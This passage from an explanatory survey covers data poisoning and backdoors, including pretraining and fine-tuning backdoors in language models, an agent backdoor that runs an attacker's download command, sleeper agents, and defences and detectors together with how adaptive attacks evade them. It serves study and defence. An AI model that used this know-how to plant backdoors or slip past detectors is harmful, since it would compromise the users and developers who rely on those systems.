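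Seventy-two pretraining runs can test only a few conditions, so Souly and colleagues did most of their ablations on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its developers had published intermediate versions, which let the team resume training partway through. For these experiments, the team planted a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German.

A model is trained on data in batches, and its parameters are adjusted after each one. Souly and colleagues varied how often a poisoned batch appeared and how much of it was poison, so that the overall poisoning rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Again the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, but the attack needed more of them when many were in the same batch. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour, but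 they did not test this directly.

Another ablation took Pythia after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of training and trained it further on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. Four of these batches were enough each time, however much clean text the model had already been trained on. But at 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250. The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs may stay constant as the dataset grows and still differ greatly from one attack to another.

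Clean accuracy, which here meant only the share of texts without the trigger in which the model stayed in English, did not fall in these runs. Because this measure is narrow, the team also ran eight standard tests of ability on one poisoned model, and none of its scores fell by more than one percentage point. Near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat at first, but further clean training soon restored it. A defender who tests a model soon after the poisoning might therefore set off the backdoor with a near-trigger that would no longer work after more clean training.

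The team then turned to fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests, and poisoned some examples so that it would comply when the trigger was present. They increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 and found that it made little difference. To summarise the results they fitted a formula,

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

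where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, an attacker who wants an 80% success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The budget falls from 3% to 0.034%, while the number hardly changes. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit almost as well, so this one is best read as a description of their data.

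They got similar results with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service. In the language-switching version, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the parameters, mattered more than the size of the dataset. When they lowered it to a sixteenth of its original value, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90. Developers choose the learning rate, so they could lower it to make poisoning harder, although this would also slow down the learning they want.

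### Later tests of the finding

Other researchers have since tested whether the number of poisoned examples also matters more than their percentage in other kinds of attack. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), the attacker wants a model to reveal its private fine-tuning data. With 100 poisoned examples, the model reproduced between 6.5% and 7.5% of the data almost word for word in one setting, and about 6% in another, as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. This supports Souly and colleagues, although a fourfold increase is a much weaker test than their hundredfold one.

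The percentage may still be the right measure for availability attacks. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, ignored backdoors and asked how much poison harms a model's ordinary performance. They trained clean and poisoned models alike, tested both on clean text and calculated

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model) / (perplexity of the clean model) − 1,

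where ε is the share of the training text that is poison. In the theory they start from, training minimises a weighted average of two losses, (1 − ε) · (loss on clean data) + ε · (loss on poison). More clean text reduces the weight of the poison and therefore the damage. A backdoor may escape this dilution because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so nothing in it corrects what the model has learned about the trigger.

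If these losses vary smoothly, a small amount of poison shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The clean model is at a minimum of the loss, so the loss rises with the square of the shift, and halving the poison should cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues instead found that the damage grew roughly as ε^a, where a was not a whole number and changed with the model's size and the length of training. They suggest that models learn much of what they know from rare examples, which would violate the assumption of smoothness.

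More clean data can even help an attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned two small models on 600 poisoned examples meant to give them a certain persona. With up to 1,000 clean examples added, the persona appeared at most 8.3% of the time on average. With 20,000 added, it appeared 71.9% of the time in one model and 77.3% in the other. The kind of clean data also mattered, since the persona almost never appeared when the clean examples were general instructions. So the number of poisoned examples doesn't always determine whether an attack works, and adding clean data is not a dependable defence.

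### What the 250 documents did not show

Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours that would be of little use to an attacker. Souly and colleagues describe more complex backdoors, including ones that lead a model to take harmful actions, as an open question. The largest model they pretrained had 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with commercial models.

The more important gap is post-training, which almost every commercial model goes through before anyone uses it. The team's results suggest that post-training could remove many backdoors. When they continued to train poisoned versions of Pythia on clean text, the attack success rate slowly fell. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had too few cases to explain why. In the Llama experiments, when all the poison came at the start, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the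 success rate close to zero.

The team also simulated safety training on a small scale by training the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training nearly eliminated it in Pythia. This is only a rough substitute for real post-training, and the team considered it unsettled whether the backdoor would survive the real process. In their ethics statement, they cite the lack of a complete, lasting attack as one reason publication was acceptable.

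### The next experiment: a backdoor in an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied complex behaviour and post-training together. The team came from Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere, and included Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, who had worked on both earlier studies. The team asked whether poison in the pretraining text alone could corrupt an agent, here a language model that carries out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The poison was meant to make the agent run a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choice.

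The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% was poison. In post-training, which used only clean data, the models learned first from example conversations and tasks, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by trial and error on tasks with automatically checked results.

One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text that might already be on a particular organisation's computers, so the attacker would not need to place anything. The table gives the results after all post-training, averaged over three seeds.

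| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, any success in 32 samples | Ordinary trigger, per sample | Rare trigger, any success in 32 samples | Rare trigger, per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The backdoor survived. To check that the poison was responsible, the team gave the same prompts to clean models, which never produced the command. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples after post-training, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tasks. Variants of the ordinary trigger that had never appeared in the poison also worked, so a defender could not rely on a list of known examples to block it.

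The averages don't show the large differences between seeds. For the middle-sized model and the ordinary trigger, results from the three runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. For the largest model the range was narrower, from 87.9% to 96.7%.

### Any success in 32

The figure of 92.7% is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 answers contained the attacker's command. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Of all the individual answers Hu and colleagues drew, 50.9% contained the command.

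Counting this way can make a weak attack look strong. If every answer had the same independent chance p of containing the command, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − p)³².

For p = 10%, the formula gives about 97%. For the rare trigger, p was 1.8% and the formula gives 44%. The team observed only 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated on a small group of prompts. The backdoor appeared in about one in six answers to those prompts and in none of the answers to the rest.

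Hu and colleagues argue that their count suits the threat, because a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This is reasonable for an attacker who targets a whole organisation. The rate per sample better indicates the danger to one user on one occasion and the likely result of a safety test. A tester who happened to use the rare trigger and sampled one answer per prompt would see the command in fewer than 2% of cases, and could easily miss it in a short test.

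The paper reports both rates, but the per-sample figures are in an appendix, and the abstract gives "roughly 92%" without explaining how it was counted. Souly and colleagues counted individual answers in their language-switching tests, so the per-sample rate of 50.9% is the one to compare with their results.

### 250 documents or 500,000?

The budgets also differ. In the study by Hu and colleagues, 0.1% of the text was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the 250 that produced gibberish. Hu and colleagues' documents were shorter, averaging about 200 tokens against 1,680, so they used only about 240 times as many tokens (100 million against 420,000).

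Hu and colleagues also tried smaller budgets. In five runs with 250 documents, covering all three model sizes, the command never appeared after post-training. Because the documents were so short, their runs with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, are a fairer comparison. With that budget and the rare trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts and in 0.07% of individual answers. That amount of text reliably planted gibberish in a pretrained model but had almost no effect here.

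This does not show that complex backdoors require a fixed percentage of poisoned documents. The behaviour was harder to learn, and post-training could have removed it. The team could not easily separate these two explanations, because the agent's behaviour is hard to measure until the model has learned the format of its tasks. They also ran only one seed for each smaller budget. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the attack succeeded on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. When results vary this erratically, one run per setting can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their percentage matters.

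The team wrote the poisoned documents in two styles, and the figures above are for the more effective one. With the other style, the full budget of 0.1% and the ordinary trigger gave 3.2% instead of 92.7% on the largest model. A defender who uses one published attack to decide how much poison to tolerate may therefore tolerate too much, because a more effective attack could succeed with the same amount.

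The evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable is mixed. In the main experiment, the attack became more effective as the models grew, and Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, however, the smallest model kept about 40% of the poison's effect after fine-tuning, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. That poison created a general preference and had no trigger, so the fine-tuning examples may have corrected it more directly. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear link with model size for only one of their four attacks, the one that revealed confidential prompts.

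Hu and colleagues end with open questions. Their agent learned to reproduce one fixed command, and they do not know whether poisoned data could teach an agent behaviour that adapts to the situation, such as adding a different subtle flaw to each program it works on. They also point out that many developers now add a stage of training on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and nobody knows how well a backdoor would survive that stage.

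### What papers report and leave out

The studies above report more than most. For their review, Fendley and colleagues searched systematically for papers on poisoning language models, selected 65 and recorded 34 characteristics of each. A paper could count towards several topics:

| Topic | Papers (of 65) |
|---|---|
| Hiding the poisoned inputs or the poisoned model from detection | 39 |
| Persistence despite defences | 35 |
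| Amount of poison needed | 28 |
| Persistence after further training | 23 |
| Persistence when the model is used for a new task | 20 |
| Poison with correct labels | 15 |

Only about a third of the papers addressed whether attacks survive further training, although many attacks matter in practice only if they do. Researchers commonly consider an attack to work if its success rate is above 90%, but they often measure that rate on the poisoned model before any further training.

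Papers that report the amount of poison usually give it as a percentage. Souly and colleagues complain that work on post-training often leaves out the number of examples, and that none of the studies they cite tested the effect of varying the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

Fendley and colleagues found that the vocabulary was inconsistent too. Some researchers call an attack stealthy when the poisoned text is hard to detect, and others when there is little of it. Some use "poisoning" only for changes to the data, while others also use it for attacks in which the attacker controls the training and hands over a finished model.

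Many papers also leave out part of the threat model, namely whether an attacker who poisons a general model knows what its eventual users will do with it. The reviewers often had to infer this assumption from how the researchers ran their tests, and they recommend that future papers state it.

Few measures are standard across tasks, so the review proposes general definitions. One of them measures how often people would disagree with the labels on the poisoned examples, replacing the usual yes-or-no description of an attack as clean-label. Collecting these judgements takes a lot of work, so researchers usually assume instead that small changes leave the label correct. This assumption is riskier for text than for images, because adding the word "no" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

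In almost all of the papers, the attacker adds or replaces data. Fendley and colleagues found very little research on poisoning by deletion, in which an attacker removes examples so that the model fails to learn something. They consider this a serious gap because developers routinely delete harmful or unhelpful material from their datasets, and an attacker who could influence those deletions could poison the model without adding any documents.

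## How defences are derived from published attacks

A published attack gives defenders a specific threat to work against. Some have used the harm an attack causes to detect poisoned examples. Others have searched poisoned models for a trace the attack leaves. A few have started from the poison budget and proved that an attacker limited to that many poisoned examples cannot change the result.

### Rejecting messages that do harm

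*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, published in 2008 by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley, presents both an attack on SpamBayes and a defence. SpamBayes is a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. It scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of a message's most informative words to classify the message as legitimate, spam or unsure.

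The attacker in this study could write the body of an email but not its headers, and the victim always marked the attacker's emails as spam. The team's "dictionary attack" used emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. After training on them, the filter treated those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate mail. When attack emails made up about 1% of a 10,000-message training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure is a little misleading because the attack emails were so long. At 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

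The team's defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures this damage one message at a time:

1. From the existing mail, the defender draws 20 messages at random as a small training set and 50 as a test set.
2. The defender trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the suspect message.
3. The defender counts how many more of the 50 test messages the second filter gets wrong.
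4. After five rounds with fresh draws, the defender averages the results and rejects the message if it did too much damage.

Nelson and colleagues tried this on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven versions of the dictionary attack, with 15 trials of each. An attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in the test set. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. Any cut-off between the two figures would have caught every attack email and no ordinary spam.

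The small training set matters because one message in 21 can shift the filter noticeably, while one in 10,001 would hardly affect it. But the defender may have to train the filter ten times to check a single message. That takes little computation for a program that counts words but is infeasible for a large neural network.

RONI failed against the paper's other attack, which aimed to block one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in that email changed its classification 60% of the time. RONI could not distinguish these attack emails from ordinary spam, because they affected a future email that was not in the test set. It would also have missed the first false message in the toy filter, because that message left all six original messages correctly classified.

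The team's second defence was to move the filter's cut-offs, because a dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. With the new cut-offs, the filter never marked legitimate mail as spam, but it classed almost all spam as "unsure", even with 1% poison.

In *interesting paper*, an April 2008 message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) described the attack results and suggested implementing RONI against the less targeted attack. In a reply with the same title, Van Gasse (2008) reported already doing something similar by intuition when training a filter by hand.

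### The traces of a backdoor

RONI does not help against a backdoor because the defender's test set does not contain the trigger. Defenders needed another method, and they found a starting point in the study that introduced the problem.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, played the part of a dishonest company hired to train a customer's model. The network they trained recognised American road signs but read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever it carried a certain sticker. They tried three stickers. Each time the network misread more than 90% of the stop signs that had one, while its accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a clean network. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They removed the note afterwards.)

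The researchers then looked inside the network. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and a neuron's output for a given input is called its activation. In one of the later layers, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active only when a sticker was present. They used this finding to make the attack do more damage after a customer retrained the network on Swedish signs.

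Two of the three researchers then used the same discovery for defence in *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), reasoning that neurons reserved for the trigger must be inactive on clean data. The defender runs clean inputs through the model, removes the neurons that hardly respond and fine-tunes the remaining network. This reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 29% against a road sign backdoor designed to cause any wrong answer, and from 90% to 37% against an attacker who had prepared for pruning. When the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer, the defence usually removed the backdoor completely.

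*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) uses a different trace of the attack, the network's internal activations. A poisoned network may label both a real speed limit sign and a stickered stop sign "speed limit", but in the second case it has recognised features of a stop sign together with the sticker. The defender therefore takes all the training examples with one label, records their activations in the last hidden layer and uses a standard algorithm to divide them into two clusters, one of which should contain the poisoned examples. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that the algorithm returns two clusters even when the data is clean, so the defender needs some further sign of poisoning, such as an unusually small cluster. The overview adds that the clusters overlap when the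 trigger is very subtle, for example a single pixel.

Activation clustering requires the training data, which a customer who downloads a finished model does not have. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses the model and some clean inputs instead. For each label, the defender searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model choose that label for any input. In a clean model, the pattern usually has to cover much of the image. A backdoored model has a shortcut to the attacker's label, so a small patch is enough. A label with an unusually small pattern is therefore suspicious, and the pattern approximates the trigger. Researchers call this search trigger inversion.

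### Spectral signatures step by step

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also look at activations, but they combine the search with a theory of when it should succeed. Their algorithm needs the training data and an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, collect the network's internal representation of every example, which is the list of activations in one of the later layers.
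3. Centre the representations by subtracting their average.
4. Find the direction along which the centred representations vary most.
5. Score each example by the square of its position along that direction.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the assumed limit.
7. Train a new network on the rest.

Suppose a class has five images, and the network represents each one as two numbers. Four clean images are at (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a poisoned one is at (10, 0). The algorithm first subtracts their average, (2, 0), which leaves horizontal positions of −2, −2, −1, −3 and 8. The images vary far more horizontally than vertically, so the algorithm scores each one by squaring its horizontal position, giving 4, 4, 1, 9 and 64. It then removes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the defender assumes are poisoned. If the defender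 assumes one and rounds 1.5 up to 2, the algorithm removes the poisoned image and the clean one at (−1, 0).

Training makes the trigger stand out, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label and the network learns to amplify it. The method does not work on the raw images, since ordinary pictures differ too much from each other for a small trigger to be noticeable.

Tran and colleagues prove that their method can separate the two groups if

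(distance between the group averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε,

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is a limit on how much either group varies in any direction. With 5% poison, the averages have to be about 11σ apart, and with 1% they have to be about 24σ apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the team did not try to find the smallest possible constant. Still, it suggests that a small amount of poison is harder to find.

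They tested the algorithm on CIFAR10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The table shows some of their runs. "Success" is the share of triggered test images that the network assigned to the attacker's class, and the last column shows how often a clean network made the same mistake.

| Attacker's class | Poisoned images added | Success before | Poisoned images left | Success after | Clean network |
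|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat (another backdoor) | 250 | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%. In the first row, the algorithm missed 57 poisoned images but the backdoor still disappeared, presumably because 57 were too few to plant it. So a defender does not have to find all the poison. The algorithm missed more poison when the attack had worked less well, which makes sense if detection relies on the network having learned the trigger.

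The algorithm discards a lot of clean data. If the defender assumes 250 poisoned images and does not know which class they are in, it removes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 images in all. Removing them did no visible harm on CIFAR10, but it might matter in a dataset with many rare cases.

Tran and colleagues also found that existing methods for detecting poison that lowers overall accuracy could not reliably detect the backdoor images. Their own method, spectral signatures, has a similar limitation. They tested it on attacks that used false labels, as *BadNets* did. When *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) applied it to a backdoor that used correctly labelled images, it found no poisoned images in most tests. Other researchers have since adapted the method to new kinds of data, including computer code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

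### Turning the budget into a proof

A defence that looks for a trace of poisoning can fail when an attack leaves none. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) assume a limit on how much poison there is, but nothing about what it looks like. Their defence is certified, meaning it comes with a proof that a prediction cannot change while the amount of poison stays below a stated budget.

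The defender divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and lets the models vote on every input. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part according to its content. For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values. If the defender instead assigned the examples to the parts in rotation, one extra example at the front would move all the others to different parts. With the content-based rule, an inserted example changes only one part, and therefore one model and at most one vote.

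Suppose 50 models classify a photograph, and 32 vote "stop sign", 12 vote "speed limit" and 6 vote for other signs. One inserted example can at most change one vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit", which reduces the lead of 20 by two. Ten insertions could at worst bring the vote to 22 to 22. If ties go to "stop sign", ten insertions cannot overturn the result, whatever they contain. Eleven might, since the vote could then be 21 to 23.

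In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the prediction is safe against

(n₁ − n₂) / 2

insertions, rounded down, when ties favour the winner. When ties favour the runner-up, the defender first subtracts one from the lead, so the example gives nine. Deleting an example counts the same as inserting one. Altering an example counts twice, because it may remove the old version from one part and add the new version to another. The certificate for ten insertions therefore covers only five alterations.

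The proof assumes that training on the same part always produces the same model. Neural networks do not normally behave this way, so Levine and Feizi fix the random starting values and sort the examples before training. The certificate guarantees only that the poison has not changed the answer, which may still be wrong.

By the same arithmetic, 250 insertions can reduce a lead by 500 votes. To withstand them, the winner needs a lead of 500, which requires at least 500 separately trained models, and with exactly 500 they would all have to agree. Real models disagree, so the defender needs more, but each additional model leaves less data for the others. The table shows the effect on three datasets. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

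| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| GTSRB (German road signs) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
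| CIFAR10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

A model can learn to recognise handwritten digits reasonably well from a few dozen examples, and on this task the defence withstands well over 250 insertions. On CIFAR10, using more models made the certificates smaller. With 1,000 models, each learned from about 50 images, and their vote was wrong more than half the time. Even the certificate for nine insertions means giving up considerable accuracy, since the ordinary network that Tran and colleagues used, which had a different design, was right more than 92% of the time.

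An attack demonstrates damage that poisoning can do, while a certificate proves a limit on that damage. On CIFAR10, 250 poisoned images were enough to plant a backdoor in an ordinary network. Levine and Feizi's voting system guarantees unchanged answers for half the test images, but only up to nine poisoned images. The two results concern different training methods, so they don't bound the same quantity. A defender who expects more than nine but fewer than 250 poisoned images has neither that guarantee nor a demonstrated attack on the voting system.

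The gap is even larger for language models. To defend against the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the pretraining experiments, a developer would have to train at least 500 language models on separate parts of the text and run all of them for every answer. The theorem also covers only classification, where the models choose from a fixed list of labels and the defender can count how many chose each one.

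Certificates are much stronger when the attacker is more limited. If the attacker can change labels but not images, every model can learn what the images look like from the whole dataset and needs only the labels from its own part. With 1,000 models on CIFAR10, this version was certified against 392 changed labels for half the test images, and the models' vote was 89.0% accurate.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates by using each example in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that there may not be much more to gain. It conjectures that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to get an input right, a dataset of N examples can tolerate at most on the order of N/n poisoned ones. Splitting the data into parts of n examples gives N/n models, which can withstand up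 to half that many insertions, so splitting is already within a constant factor of the conjectured limit. If the conjecture is true, any big improvement has to come from models that learn from fewer examples.

### Scanning language models for backdoors

Trigger inversion is harder to apply to language models. *Neural Cleanse* tries each label in turn, but a language model can produce any sequence of tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token outputs, and the defender does not know which one the attacker chose.

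In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues proposed searching for the attacker's output rather than the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence has also learned to predict each word of it from the previous ones. Given the first token of that sentence after an ordinary prompt, the model tends to supply the rest, even without the trigger. The scanner therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token and checks whether the model continues in the same way after many different prompts. It needs about 20 clean prompts and the model's output probabilities, but not its parameters.

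Shen and colleagues tested 153 models and report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the methods they adapted from earlier work. ROC-AUC is the chance that a scanner rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", language models with backdoors that survived ordinary safety training. For *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft recreated two of these backdoors, one that made a model repeat a hostile sentence and one that made it write insecure code, and looked for anything that poisoned models had in common.

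They found that the models had memorised their poison. When the team gave a model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a conversation, the model often produced whole examples from its fine-tuning data, and it reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner uses this in four steps:

1. It prompts the model in this way with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
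2. It looks for fragments that recur in the outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It adds each fragment to ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the fragment while reading the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its output differs from what it would normally write.
4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes the output substantially.

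The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed sentence and five of six with insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. That would be far too high for a website that hosts thousands of models. In the misses the team describes, the trigger either did not appear among the recurring fragments or did not rank in the top ten.

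The scanner benefits because many backdoors respond to inexact versions of their triggers. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so a defender who recovers part of a trigger may have enough to activate the backdoor. This could depend on when the defender scans the model, since Souly and colleagues found that near-triggers stopped working after further clean training.

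Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their own models. It detected 43%, 92% and 77% of the backdoors in three model families, while their Microsoft scanner detected 67%, 100% and 83%. The comparison is approximate because BAIT's percentages correspond to fractions of 7 and 13 models, but the table lists 6 and 12. The team may have counted an extra model in each family. BAIT can also examine models offered only as an online service, which the Microsoft scanner cannot do because it requires the model's files.

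All the backdoors in the Microsoft tests came from fine-tuning, so the results do not establish that a model would also reveal 250 poisoned documents scattered through its pretraining text. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defence and says it works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response.

### Triggers that are not fixed phrases

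A trigger can also be a subject or a situation, in which case there may be no recurring phrase to find. A defender may still be able to learn roughly what the trigger is like. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that, for a public copy of a sleeper agent, found prompts resembling the trigger. For another model, which dropped its safety rules when a request stood between two lines of Shakespeare, the method pointed to requests disguised as role play with an archaic character. None of these prompts activated the backdoors, so they could give an investigator a lead but would not prove that a model is dangerous.

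Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier task, in which the defender already knows the harmful behaviour and wants to find out which circumstances trigger it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Defenders can also monitor for the backdoor while the model is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work on sleeper agents in which simple classifiers used the model's activations to predict when it was about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. Some of these classifiers had been trained without examples of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor. The objection is fair for checks made before the model is used, but during use the attacker supplies the trigger.

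A defender who can recognise a backdoor in a model's activations may still not know how to switch it off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German, a harmless behaviour similar to the one Souly and colleagues planted. Patterns in the activations separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Removing some of these patterns suppressed the behaviour, but others had no effect on it. A defender who removed the pattern that best detected the trigger might therefore leave the backdoor working.

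*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) returns to the idea behind *Fine-Pruning*. It studies backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests and finds that the trigger makes such a request look harmless in the model's internal representations. Words other than the original trigger had the same effect, which agrees with Microsoft's finding that triggers are imprecise.

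In November 2026, Khilar showed in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that a defender may be able to find a backdoor's trigger without running the model. A statistic calculated from a fine-tuned model's parameters ranks every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to belong to a trigger. Khilar fixed the selection rule before creating the test backdoors, which guards against adjusting it to fit the results. For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Khilar then trained eight models to evade this kind of scan. The trigger still ranked first somewhere in each model's parameters, but the rule takes the highest score from anywhere in the model, and it picked out other tokens. Khilar attributes this failure to selection rules that depend on the size of the suspect model's own parameters, which the attacker can adjust,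 and leaves the problem unsolved.

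## How new attacks test published defences

Khilar's scan of model parameters would have looked perfect if Khilar had tested it only on ordinary backdoors. Designers of a defence can study a published attack while they decide what to look for, so stopping that attack is weak evidence that the defence would stop a real attacker, who can study the defence too.

### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers design an adaptive attack with knowledge of the defence they want to test. Suppose the defender of the toy spam filter from the first section deletes every training message labelled "legitimate" that has a score above 6. Against the original attack, this rule seems to work perfectly, because it removes the three false messages with a score of 10 and the threshold stays at 5.

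The defender could instead ask how much harm any three false messages could do if they survived the rule. Surviving messages score at most 6, so the average of the legitimate group is at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 6 + 6 + 6) / 6 = 4, and the threshold is at most 6. With no rule, three false messages raised the threshold to 7. The rule therefore halves the damage, which is useful but much less effective than it appeared in the first test.

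Defenders can rarely calculate the worst case for a real model, so they have to test their defence by attacking it themselves. A successful attack shows that the defence does not work as claimed, but if the attack fails, a better attacker might still succeed. The defenders have also usually spent months on the defence and hope it will withstand the attack.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 and found that about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. The share was about 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. (Their introduction says that researchers "almost never" test defences in this way, which their own count contradicts.)

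When researchers do test each other's defences, the result is what Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, call a rapid arms race, in which someone builds a method on an assumption and someone else soon breaks it. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, for example, broke the assumption behind the spectral signatures defence. Other researchers have since built attacks that are inconspicuous in the activations but visible in the images, and attacks that are inconspicuous in the images but visible in the activations. Defenders who follow this work learn which assumptions have failed and which kinds of evidence to combine.

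### Data sanitisation, 2017 and 2018

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried to anticipate new attacks by calculating the worst case. They studied data sanitisation, in which the defender removes suspicious examples and trains on the rest. Their filter removed examples too far from the average of their class, and the model was an SVM. The attacker knew the clean data and the defence, and wanted to lower the model's overall accuracy by adding examples equal in number to a fraction ε of the clean ones.

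To get an upper limit on the damage, take any fixed model. No poisoned example can cost it more than the worst example that the filter lets through, so its total loss, per clean example, is at most

(average loss on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss on any permitted example).

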